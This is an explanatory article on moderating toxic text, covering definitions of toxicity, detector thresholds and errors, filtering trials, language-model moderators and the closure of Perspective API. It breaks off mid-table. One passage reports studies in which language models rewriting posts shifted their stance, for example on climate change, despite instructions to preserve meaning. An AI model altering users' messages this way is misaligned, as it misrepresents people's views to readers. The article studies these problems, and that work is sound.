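# Filtering and rewriting toxic text, and what is lost in the process

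## What counts as harmful text and what can be done about it

Websites, publishers and companies that build artificial intelligence handle far more text than their staff can read, and some of it is abusive, dangerous or worthless. They have two main ways of dealing with it. Filtering removes or withholds text that a rule or a piece of software marks as harmful or low-quality. Detoxification rewrites toxic text to remove the abuse while keeping the meaning. (Detoxifying a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, means making it produce toxic text less often.) Both methods usually remove some information along with the harm, and the amount depends on how the text is treated.

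Suppose a resident posts this on a town council's page: "You useless idiots have left the streetlight on Mill Road broken since March, and my mother fell there last night." The comment insults the council's staff, but it also reports a fault, a date and an injury. If a moderator deletes it, the council may never hear about the light. Software that masks listed words keeps the facts and replaces "idiots" with asterisks, but it leaves "useless" in place, and readers can easily guess the masked word. A warning label hides the unchanged comment behind a click, so readers who don't click miss all of it. A rewrite might run: "The streetlight on Mill Road has been broken since March, and my mother fell there last night. The council should have fixed it." That keeps the facts and some of the blame. Whether it keeps enough is arguable, since the resident thinks the staff are incompetent, not merely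 late. Cutting the last sentence too would remove the accusation. Researchers use the term "meaning preservation" for how much of a message's content and stance a rewrite keeps.

### Toxicity and its neighbours

Toxic text is rude, hateful, threatening or abusive language, as judged by a stated definition or group of raters. There is no standard definition. The best known is from Perspective API, a scoring service run by the Google unit Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) traced how Jigsaw built the service and found that its paid raters worked from a looser instruction, which let them mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or otherwise somewhat likely to drive someone away. Raters could therefore mark a rude remark as toxic even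 if nobody would leave over it, which doesn't fit the published definition. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) count this mismatch among the service's basic faults.

They also dispute that toxic text affects everyone the same way, since the same post can repel some readers and engage others. They cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on the platforms. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report a trial with 100,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor that cut views of offensive posts by 95% and found no significant change in how often people visited. Neither result fits well with defining toxic text as text that makes people leave. But both studies measured use of a whole platform,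 and a person can leave an argument without leaving the site.

Hate speech has a narrower target. In *Understanding hate speech*, the United Nations defines it as communication that attacks or demeans people for their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. The definition excludes attacks on states, public officials and tenets of faith, and the UN acknowledges that human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The streetlight comment is toxic but not hate speech, because the resident attacks the staff for their work. A paragraph claiming that members of some religion are born liars is hate speech even if it is politely worded.

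Profanity is a matter of vocabulary alone. "That was a bloody brilliant goal" attacks nobody, and *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) points out that swearing marks solidarity or humour in some settings, while in others a mild-looking slight to an elder does more damage than an open obscenity. False claims harm by misleading and can be perfectly friendly in tone. Dangerous instructions, such as a recipe for a poison, may be worded neutrally. Low-quality text (spam, incoherent rambling, empty filler) need not hurt anyone, but it wastes readers' time and is of little use for training a model. Moderators at the *New York Times*, whose archive of 16 million comments was used to build some of Jigsaw's detectors, had separate labels for attacks on other commenters and for incoherent or "unsubstantial" remarks. Yet Jigsaw also used that archive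 to build a single score for whether the newspaper would reject a comment for any reason, which does not separate abusive comments from dull ones. According to Rieder and Skop, other news outlets adopted this score.

Researchers also define toxicity differently. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), it covers hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. *Toxicity in Online Platforms and AI Systems* (Khapre, Mersha and colleagues, 2025) treats toxicity and harm as synonyms and includes fake news. Two studies that each report the "toxic share" of a collection may therefore have counted quite different things.

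### Writing about harm and doing harm

An article on suicide prevention and a page that glamorises suicide share much of their vocabulary. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by intent. It classes a page as topical if it discusses a harmful subject neutrally or to inform, toxic if it promotes or enables the harm, and safe if it is unrelated to the subject. An encyclopedia's history of American riots and IBM's introduction to ethical hacking are topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. "Toxic" here includes false health claims and criminal instructions, so it is much broader than rudeness. Harmful pages can also look innocent. One of the paper's toxic examples, a set of tips for making oneself vomit without being overheard, is on a website about soundproofing.

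To see how common each kind is, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o label three million web pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Common Crawl is a public web archive, while C4 and FineWeb are collections whose makers had already filtered them for training language models.

| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

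C4 has about three informative pages about harm for every harmful page, so a filter that went by subject matter alone would remove mostly informative pages. The percentages are estimates. On 491 pages labelled by hand by two specialists, 87% of the pages the model marked as toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic ones. Those test pages held far more harmful material than the ordinary web does, so the share of false alarms among the three million is probably higher. The model did worse on hate and violence, largely because of news reports that repeat a hateful statement without endorsing it.

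Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to people who quote abuse to object to it. For example, a moderator who writes that they have deleted a comment calling some group dumb has not insulted anyone, but software can still detect the insult in the text.

### How software marks text

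A detector scores text for toxicity or quality. It can be a word list, a trained classifier or a prompted language model. A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text, and it writes by repeating such predictions. This first round of learning is called pretraining, and the text is called the pretraining data. A trained classifier learns a narrower task from examples that people have labelled, for instance as "toxic" or "not toxic".

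Many classifiers work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Software can compare texts by the distance between their embeddings. "Idiot" should be close to "moron" and far from "streetlight". In the version of Jigsaw's system that Rieder and Skop describe, an algorithm gave each word a list of hundreds of numbers or more, based on which words appeared near it in very large collections of text. A neural network then learned which combinations were associated with the raters' label. Because words with similar meanings have similar numbers, a classifier can catch an insult that nobody put on a list.

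To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which text is treated as harmful. In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of messages from the social network Parler, the classifier Detoxify gave 0.84 to a message calling a named person "a lyin POS", 0.51 to "Catch them and throw them all in prison" and 0.10 to "Time to boycott Amazon". A platform would hide two of these messages with a threshold of 0.50, but only one with 0.70. Nextdoor used 0.70 in the trial that cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but with a different detector, and scores from different detectors are not necessarily comparable. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean worse abuse. Jigsaw describes its score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, so a playground insult that everybody recognises can score higher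 than a veiled threat.

Detectors can wrongly mark harmless text as harmful (a false positive) or miss harmful text (a false negative). For example, the classifier ToxicBERT flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025). Newer detectors make odder mistakes. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". False negatives include hatred expressed in code words that only insiders understand. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text. Filtering becomes over-filtering when the loss of harmless text outweighs the harm prevented.

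### Four places to treat text

The earliest opportunity to deal with harmful text is in the data a model learns from. The company that trains the model, or whoever compiled the collection it uses, decides what to filter. The people who wrote the pages have no say and seldom find out. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective scores to filter training data, so a threshold that a researcher chose for convenience can determine which text is excluded from a model's training. Reversing that decision later requires more training.

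Developers and businesses that build products on the model can instead act on its output. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists several methods, including steering word choice as the model writes, editing its internal representations, and adding guardrails, which are separate checks on input or output. The model may still have learned from the toxic text. Users see a refusal or a milder answer and usually cannot tell what it replaced.

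A platform's owners write its rules, and employees, volunteers and software apply them to posts. Sites also decide how to use the toxicity scores that software produces. Some use them to warn writers before they post, others to sort the queue for human moderators or to publish low-scoring comments without review. Platforms can also hide a post without deleting it and let readers choose to see it, but the platform's default usually decides what readers see. In an earlier Nextdoor trial, members could switch any thread from "Filter Comments" to "All Comments", and Grüning and Katsaros report that they did so in under 1% of the cases where the switch appeared.

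The last place to intervene is the reader's own screen, which leaves the original unchanged for everyone else. Jigsaw's browser add-on Tune has a dial for how much toxicity to let through. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, go further with DIY-MOD, an extension that lets readers describe in ordinary language what they want to avoid, then blurs or rewrites only the matching parts of a post. One of the people they interviewed had recently miscarried and found a friend's pregnancy announcement devastating. No platform could sensibly ban such a post, and she did not want to lose the friend. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a similar extension that rewrites manipulative wording and has a button to restore the original, though its automatic mode covers each new item until the rewrite is ready, so the reader sees the altered version first. Changing text only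 on the reader's screen does nothing about a threat that everyone else can still read, and Rashed and Jahanbakhsh accept that platforms must take down clearly illegal material.

### The trouble with the word "toxic"

A toxicity score of 0.84 is derived from people's votes on whether a comment was rude, though it looks like a toxicologist's measurement of a poison, which doesn't depend on opinion. Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie (2023), in *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, argue that the language of health is used politically, to justify removals while avoiding the hard questions about who should govern public speech. Part of their evidence comes from interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups, whom Facebook had not trained to make these decisions. Iyer (2024), in *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation*, recounts that the moderators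 applied "toxic" to a single exchange, a person or a whole group. One could not explain why certain posts turn out badly and said "we just know". Another knew the word only from talk about romantic relationships. The metaphor also makes the platforms look better, since a company that diagnoses toxicity seems like the doctor rather than the owner of the premises where people fell ill. Maloney and Fathallah (2024), in *Toxic*, add that such a biological term implies a need for outside intervention. The metaphor is easy to find in the technical literature. Khapre and colleagues, for example, call toxicity "a fatal disease", with detection as the diagnosis and detoxification as the cure.

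Surveys of raters support the critics' main point, that judgements of toxicity depend on who is rating. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had suffered harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, had 6,822 posts about eight groups rated both by members of the group concerned and by outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, except in posts about Asian people, where they more often missed harm that members saw.

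Berezin and colleagues conclude that toxicity lies in the audience's reaction, not in the text. They define an exchange as toxic when an audience perceives a breach of its norms and suffers stress as a result, so obscene abuse in Chinese scores low if the recipient can't read Chinese. This definition is reasonable for a conversation but much harder to apply to a page in a training collection. The page has no particular recipient whose stress anyone could measure, so whoever filters the collection has to imagine one.

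Even so, the label is not arbitrary. Members and outsiders agreed on nearly three quarters of the posts in *ModelCitizens*, and the two specialists who labelled web pages for Mendu and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But a toxicity figure means little unless readers know whose definition and whose raters produced it. Bacteria in water can be counted without this information, which is one reason to be careful about comparing filtering text to boiling food.

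## Deciding whether to treat text: the comparison with boiling food

A household that boils its river water does not test every cupful first. Heat kills nearly all the germs wherever they are, costs little and leaves the water fit to drink. The same reasoning gives an argument for cleaning up text:

1. Raw text carries harm that readers cannot reliably spot.
2. A cheap treatment destroys most of that harm.
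3. Most of the text's value survives the treatment.
4. So people should treat text before they read it.

A reader commenting on *human infohazards*, an essay about people who spread ideas by provoking outrage, compares cooking to getting people off feeds that rank posts by engagement. Leaving those feeds is closer to skipping the meal, whereas the argument above is about how treatment changes food that people still eat.

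### Harm to readers

Toxic text differs from contaminated food in that most people notice an insult but cannot see salmonella. It is more plausible that readers miss harm that builds up slowly. In *LLM Applications I Want To See* (an LLM is a large language model), the writer Sarah Constantin proposes software that colours text by its likely emotion, so that a person in a bad mood might notice that they have been reading angry posts all day.

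One experiment provides evidence for a slow effect. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every post, comment and reply that scored above 0.3 on the classifier Detoxify. This lasted six weeks, and the group was not told. Their own writing became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension did not hide anything they wrote. People apparently pick up abusive language from their feeds.

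Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar extension and found that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health rather than improving it. They followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit and measured anxiety and depression with standard clinical questionnaires. Six weeks of hiding toxic posts raised symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, about a third the size of the benefit that another trial had found for a mindfulness app. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. For some participants, the extension instead hid an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless content, and their symptoms did not change.

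Loneliness rose even more, by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds were mostly posts from friends and other peers, and most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable affiliation came from the reader's own side. A friend's furious post about an election may be rude, but it shows what the friend cares about that week. One trial with 664 desktop users isn't conclusive. Still, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the result was inconvenient for one of their two funders, Jigsaw, whose Perspective score they used to choose which posts to hide.

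The researchers tested deleting posts, though, and boiling doesn't delete food. The extension removed each toxic post and closed the gap, so hiding an insult also hid the friend who wrote it. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts instead, and treating posts from peers more lightly than those from influencers and institutions. Rewriting a post so that the friend stayed visible might avoid the loneliness, but they did not test this.

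Another difference is that bad food harms the person who eats it, while the victim of a hateful post may never read it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues point to strong evidence that reducing the supply of hateful content can reduce hate crimes offline. Treating text could therefore be worthwhile even if readers gain nothing, but this is a different argument from the comparison with boiling, since food is boiled to protect the person who eats it.

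### How abuse spreads

The comparison with germs also implies that abuse spreads the way germs do, which the philosopher Mihaela Popa-Wyatt thinks is at best half right. In *Democratized Speech and the Spread of Social Ills*, an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Popa-Wyatt calls measles a simple contagion, because one exposure can be enough, and hatred a complex one, like joining a protest or changing one's diet. People adopt hatred after several members of their circle have endorsed it, and almost nobody becomes a committed misogynist because of a single tweet. Popa-Wyatt compares platforms to what oncologists call a promoter, which does not cause the first mutation but lets the mutated cells multiply. People earn likes by being slightly more contemptuous than the rest of the group, and the feed shows them a crowd that seems to agree.

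The distinction matters when a filter catches only part of the abuse. Suppose it removes half the hateful posts from everyone's feed. If hatred spread like measles, with a 5% chance of infection per post, a person who would have seen eight posts now sees four, and the risk falls from 34% to 19%. If it instead takes five posts from different acquaintances to win someone over, four have no effect, and the filter protects this person completely. But it does not protect someone whose feed had twenty such posts and now has ten. Filtering single posts may therefore work best for people on the fringe of a hateful community and worst for those inside it. Popa-Wyatt would rather disrupt the reinforcement, and suggests taxing platforms for some of the harm they spread.

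### Heat and inspection

Mainelli (2026) recounts in *Digital Backwash* how John Snow used maps and statistics to trace London's 1854 cholera outbreak, which killed 616 people, to a pump a metre from a cesspit. He did not have to rely on anyone's opinion of the water, as toxicity scoring must rely on raters' opinions of a text. With a threshold of 0.33, the 2026 trial hid some posts that nearly two thirds of raters would have let through.

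A cook can boil water without testing it first, because heat treats clean and contaminated water alike. A filter has to inspect each text and discard whatever fails, so a mistake either lets toxic text through or throws out harmless text. The closest equivalent to boiling is a program that rewrites everything. VV's *Civilifier*, a Firefox add-on whose page in Mozilla's catalogue lists no users, comes close. It uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to detoxify tweets as the user reads them.

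Rewriting every post, like boiling all food, means that no toxic post escapes treatment because a detector misjudged it, but harmless posts are rewritten too. In the 2025 experiment, 7% of the content scored above the threshold, so a universal rewriter would have altered 93 acceptable items for every seven it was meant to clean.

Rewriting text can do harm, as boiling food can. Boiling vegetables removes some of their vitamin C, and it doesn't destroy the toxin that *Staphylococcus* bacteria may have produced in food before it was cooked, just as a polite rewrite can leave a false accusation in place. Unlike boiling, though, rewriting with a language model tends to favour one side of an issue. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares people's posts with a model's versions of them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 14.9% of the posts that opposed acknowledging climate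 change came out in favour, while 0.6% moved the other way. On abortion, 5.6% of the posts against it came out in favour, and 0.9% did the reverse. Software judged which side each text was on, so some of these changes may be its mistakes, but the mistakes would have to be very lopsided to explain the gap.

At the climate rates, a debate split 500 to 500 would look like 571 to 429 after the model processed it. That would mislead anyone who wanted to know what people think about climate change, even though some readers may welcome the shift.

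Asking the model to be careful helps only a little. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, reports on a study in which AI tools kept nudging posts toward one side of a debate despite instructions to preserve the meaning. *Stance Drift* (2026) found the same failure in several models, and changing the prompt, the output format and how the model selects words reduced it only partly. Some models mishandled negation. Others mistook a supporter's cautious wording, such as an admission that the other side had a point, for opposition. Models also often reversed propositions containing the word "ban".

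Treatment can also keep every fact but remove the sense of alarm. A writer for the *Columbia Journalism Review* who got the news from ChatGPT found the reports misty and soothing, as if there were nothing to worry about. That afternoon a friend sent the writer a 49-minute recording of Volodymyr Zelensky's Oval Office meeting with Donald Trump, in which Trump yelled about rare earths. The writer called the actual news "bizarre", which a reader of the calm version would not have known.

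### Imperfect treatment

Someone who favours treatment can accept all of this and still argue that imperfect treatment may be better than none, just as people boil vegetables even though doing so removes some vitamins. In the 2025 experiment, hiding 7% of the content cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%, a large reduction for the amount hidden. However, this figure is based on classifier scores, so it leaves out any toxicity the classifier missed. Some of the benefit was probably also lost because people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, where the extension hid nothing. The platforms also lost money, since the treated group saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook.

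A less selective treatment did worse. Kalra (2025) ran an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, replacing the usual ranked feed with randomly chosen posts for some of them. Their exposure to hateful content fell by 27%, but their use of the platform fell by 35%, and they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts. Northwestern University (2026) describes a gentler method that ranks toxic posts and the most prolific posters lower and constructive conversation higher. It reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The platforms and definitions differ too much to rank the methods exactly. Still, inspecting text seems worth the effort despite the mistakes, whereas a cook does better to boil all the water without testing it first.

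### News from 4chan

Treatment may be most useful for text that most people would otherwise not read. In January 2020, some of the early discussion of COVID-19 took place on sites like 4chan, an anonymous message board where racist language is common. Anyone who wanted to learn there about the deadly new epidemic in China had to read the abuse too. Constantin proposes an app that would remove the jokes, rhetoric and opinion from such a source and list its concrete factual claims in fairly neutral language.

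A thread might contain posts from four users. The first claims, with a slur, that a hospital in Wuhan has run out of beds. The second says the first invented a similar story last month. The third jokes that everybody will be dead by Easter, and the fourth has just bought three months' supply of rice. A digest would report the hospital claim and perhaps the rice. It would drop the joke, and it might drop the second post as a squabble between users, though that post is the best reason to doubt the hospital claim. The digest's neutral wording would make an anonymous rumour sound like a news agency's report. It would also lose the users' fear, which might have been a clue that something serious was happening.

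Constantin doesn't much like automatic summaries, because she worries that they miss something important, and she asks why people who want the content don't simply read the original. In 4chan's case, they obviously don't want to read the original. A digest is a poor substitute for the full thread, but most people would never have opened the thread. For them, even a patchy list of rumours, marked as rumours, could have been more useful in January 2020 than nothing. A link from each claim to the original post would let a suspicious reader check it.

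The podcaster Nate Hagens (2026) makes a less flattering comparison with food in *Ultra-Processed Information*. He likens the coming flood of AI-written text to industrial food, which can leave people overfed but undernourished because it is high in calories and low in nutrients. The nutrients stand for measurement, sourcing, expertise and accountability, which AI-written text does not automatically have. Food companies look for the "bliss point", the mixture of salt, sugar and fat that people find hardest to resist, and Hagens expects producers of AI text to do the same with novelty and righteous anger.

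Hagens gives no measurements of how such text affects people, and is writing about AI content in general rather than cleaned-up posts. Yet the comparison fits the 4chan digest better than boiling does. A boiled carrot is still recognisably the same carrot, whereas the digest is a new product whose ingredients the reader can't see. If the company that makes it earns its money from attention, it also has a reason to make the digest more enticing. However, Hagens recommends asking whether a claim can be traced to a person or institution with a reputation at stake, and an anonymous 4chan post fails that test even before processing.

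### A rule for deciding

A more modest principle is to treat text when the harm prevented outweighs the information lost plus the resources used in treatment. This principle does not require the premises about boiling to hold for all text. Whether to treat a text then depends on who is reading it and why.

In this example with invented numbers, two collections each contain 50 toxic posts and 950 harmless ones. The same filter removes 40 of the toxic posts from each collection and, by mistake, 38 of the harmless ones. One collection is a children's forum, where each toxic post does 10 points of harm and contains 1 point of useful information. The other is an archive for researchers who study online abuse. A toxic post does them only 1 point of harm because they know what they are opening, and it is worth 8 points to them because abuse is their subject. A harmless post is worth 2 points in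 both collections, and running the filter on either one subtracts 20 points.

| | Children's forum | Research archive |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 40 × 10 = 400 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Information lost with toxic posts | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 × 8 = 320 |
| Information lost with harmless posts | 38 × 2 = 76 | 38 × 2 = 76 |
| Cost of filtering | 20 | 20 |
| Balance | +264 | −376 |

The forum should use the filter, but the archive should not, partly because the archive's readers are thick-skinned. Even if each toxic post did them 10 points of harm, as it does the children, the filter would prevent 400 points of harm at a loss of 416. The deciding reason is that the abuse is itself the evidence. jimrandomh, a developer of the discussion site LessWrong, makes a similar point about public forums, comparing demands to delete a bad post with demands to destroy police body-camera footage.

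The rule can also be used to choose between treatments. Suppose a warning label subtracts 10 points from the score, loses no information because anyone can click through it, and prevents half as much harm as the filter. The label then scores +190 on the forum, which is worse than filtering, and +10 in the archive, where it is worth adding even though deletion would lose far more than it gained.

In practice, points are much harder to assign, and the sum hides who bears the losses, because the people whose harmless posts disappear are seldom the ones the filter protects. Even the largest entry, the harm prevented, can have the wrong sign. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues estimated that filtering a person's feed in their 2026 trial reduced that person's well-being by about $158. If that estimate is right, the harm prevented to those readers was negative even before counting the lost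 information, and only benefits to other people could have justified the filter.

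## Detecting harmful text and setting the threshold

To filter toxic comments, a children's forum first has to find them. It can use a word list, a classifier trained on human ratings, or a language model given a written policy.

### Word lists

A word-list filter checks each word of a comment against a list and flags the comment if any word matches. This takes very little computation, even for millions of comments, and a moderator can add a new insult in seconds. But the filter misses abuse that uses only ordinary words, such as "people like you shouldn't be allowed to have children". Fasching and Lelkes (2025) note in *Model-Dependent Moderation* that keyword matching found very little of the hate speech in real-world data.

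Respelling also defeats a word list easily. Readers understand "id1ot" at once, but a filter searching for "idiot" misses it. The moderator can add the variants, but if each of the five letters has three recognisable forms, the word has 243 spellings, even without added dots or spaces. A filter might delete all spaces first to catch "a s s", but it would then match the same word in "as soon as possible".

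### Classifiers trained on ratings

To build a classifier, people label thousands of comments under some policy, and a program adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the policy, only examples labelled under it. Running a classifier is fast and cheap, but the labelling is expensive, and changing the policy means retraining, often with new labels.

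Classifiers often fail on text that differs from their training examples. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three trained annotators label each one. They then tested publicly available detectors, most of them classifiers, using average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks hateful text above the rest (100% is perfect). The detectors averaged 87% on sentences written for testing, 40% on the datasets academics normally use, and 9% on the random tweets.

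The trouble arose partly because the academic datasets contained too little political hatred, which was common on Twitter. Detectors did better where the datasets covered the same targets as the tweets, but the number of labelled examples made no significant difference. The detectors also confused hatred with rudeness. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country rated most hateful, about a third were offensive but not hateful. These were 2024 detectors, and the large platforms have private ones that may do better.

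A classifier that works with whole words has much the same weakness as a word list, since it may have no embedding for a misspelling such as "idiiot". The version of Perspective that Fasching and Lelkes tested reads text character by character, so a misspelt insult still resembles the original. But harmless text can also resemble hateful text, and Tonneau and colleagues found detectors giving high scores to harmless tweets that were a few letters away from hateful ones, such as a complaint about emigration. Negation is another difficulty, because "you are an idiot" and "you are not an idiot" share almost every word. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) proposes adding logical rules to Perspective to handle negation.

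People can also evade a classifier by rewording the abuse, and language models make this easy. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors performed poorly on hate speech written by newer language models, which have a larger vocabulary.

### Language models that read a policy

A moderator using a language model writes the rules in ordinary language and supplies them with the comment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, returns a verdict and its reasoning. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating without first labelling thousands of examples, and could change the rule by editing a sentence. Other models return a score. Google's ShieldGemma gives the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether a text breaks the policy. *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of how such models treat reclaimed slurs, counted any score above 0.5 as a violation.

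In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the policy of the social network Bluesky, which is about 3,000 words long (Meta's is 26,000). The researchers compared the models' decisions on 1,000 random posts with their own labels and with the decisions of Bluesky's existing system, which combines software and human moderators.

| Detector | Flags that were right | Unsafe posts found |
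|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's system | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |

Bluesky's system produced no false positives but missed nearly all of the unsafe posts. The models found most of them but also flagged many safe posts. "Unsafe" here includes pornography and gore as well as rudeness, and many of the posts had images. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, so a few different decisions would change the percentages noticeably.

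When the models received only the names and descriptions of the forbidden categories, they flagged far too much. Adding the specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. But Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written policy does not completely control what a model does with it. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 to justify its decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, it never cited about half of the 177 rules. This may only mean that those rules applied to few of the posts.

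The models are also expensive or slow to run. Running Gemini 3.5 on all 4,000 posts in the study cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy it received. At that rate, a million posts would cost $6,500 to $12,250. Gemma 4 is free to download, but on the researchers' equipment it processed 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so a million would take two weeks.

Simple respelling probably works less well against a language model, because its pretraining data contains many typing errors. New code words are harder to detect, although a moderator who learns of one can add it to the policy the same day.

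A classifier can still be the better choice for a stable policy. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports results from a test that gave models several policies at once and counted a wrong answer under any of them as failure. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. Both are 2025 models.

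### The rise and closure of Perspective API

For years, people usually measured toxicity by sending text to Perspective API. Jigsaw had trained it on comments that people rated from very toxic to very healthy, and anyone could submit a comment and receive a score between 0 and 1. By February 2021, the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

Researchers came to depend on Perspective partly because it was free and easy to use. It also performed well by the standards of the field. On the random tweets in *HateDay*, it beat the best open-source classifiers in every language except German, though it lost to one on tweets from Nigeria. Once many papers had reported Perspective scores, anyone who wanted to compare a new method with older ones needed Perspective too. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. Even in May 2026, with the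 closure approaching, the replication study *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) relied on its scores. The free service allowed one query a second, so scoring a million comments would take about eleven and a half days.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found signs of updates that Jigsaw had not formally announced. These updates left the scores in older datasets out of date. Suppose one team measured its language model in 2020 and another measured a new model in 2023. If the second model scored lower, readers couldn't tell without version numbers whether it was less toxic or Perspective had become more lenient.

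Hartmann and colleagues consider it worse that researchers used Perspective both to prepare training data and to evaluate the resulting models. DExperts, a method for steering a model away from toxic words, was trained on examples labeled with Perspective scores and then graded with Perspective. Other researchers used Perspective to filter training data and to test the models trained on what was left.

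Using Perspective both to train a model and to evaluate it can hide Perspective's mistakes. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, warns that Perspective's standard setting would flag an affectionate "I love you man" with an obscenity in the middle. A developer who trains a model to get low Perspective scores may therefore stop it from swearing affectionately. When the developer then checks the model with Perspective, its toxicity appears to have fallen. Some of that fall may be real and some may be lost warmth, but the developer can't tell them apart from the score. If Perspective also misses a kind of veiled insult, the model can keep producing it and still get a low toxicity score.

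Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much this loop distorted results. They also point out that Perspective's faults are better known than those of its closed competitors because Jigsaw published unusually full documentation. Still, a separate measure, such as human ratings, would have been an obvious precaution.

The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no help with moving to another service. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to publish the versions of the model and the instructions it gave to raters.

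### What has replaced it

No single service has replaced Perspective. Detoxify is free to download, so users can keep an exact copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but its thirteen categories are fixed, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name, which was one of the problems with Perspective.

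Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma accept a written policy, so whoever writes the policy chooses the definition of harm, but the models may not follow it well. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that a version of Llama Guard scored 0.14 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that were right with the share of unsafe posts found. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. Supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

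Discourse's staff now direct forum owners to a tool that uses a general language model to sort posts according to each community's needs. One owner complained that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their forum, and another user replied that it was several versions out of date. A forum can simply upgrade, but researchers who do so in the middle of a study can no longer compare their results. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend downloadable models with version numbers, checked against human labels where possible.

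### Seven detectors and the same sentences

To test how much the choice of detector matters, Fasching and Lelkes ran seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and added a phrase such as "are a plague on society". Many also included a call to action, ranging from protest to extermination. About 959,000 of the sentences were hateful, and the rest were positive or neutral. Because the wording was the same for every group, any difference in the scores had to come from the group's name or from the detector.

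The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with the moderation service of the French company Mistral. Six of the systems scored hateful sentences about these two groups as follows:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
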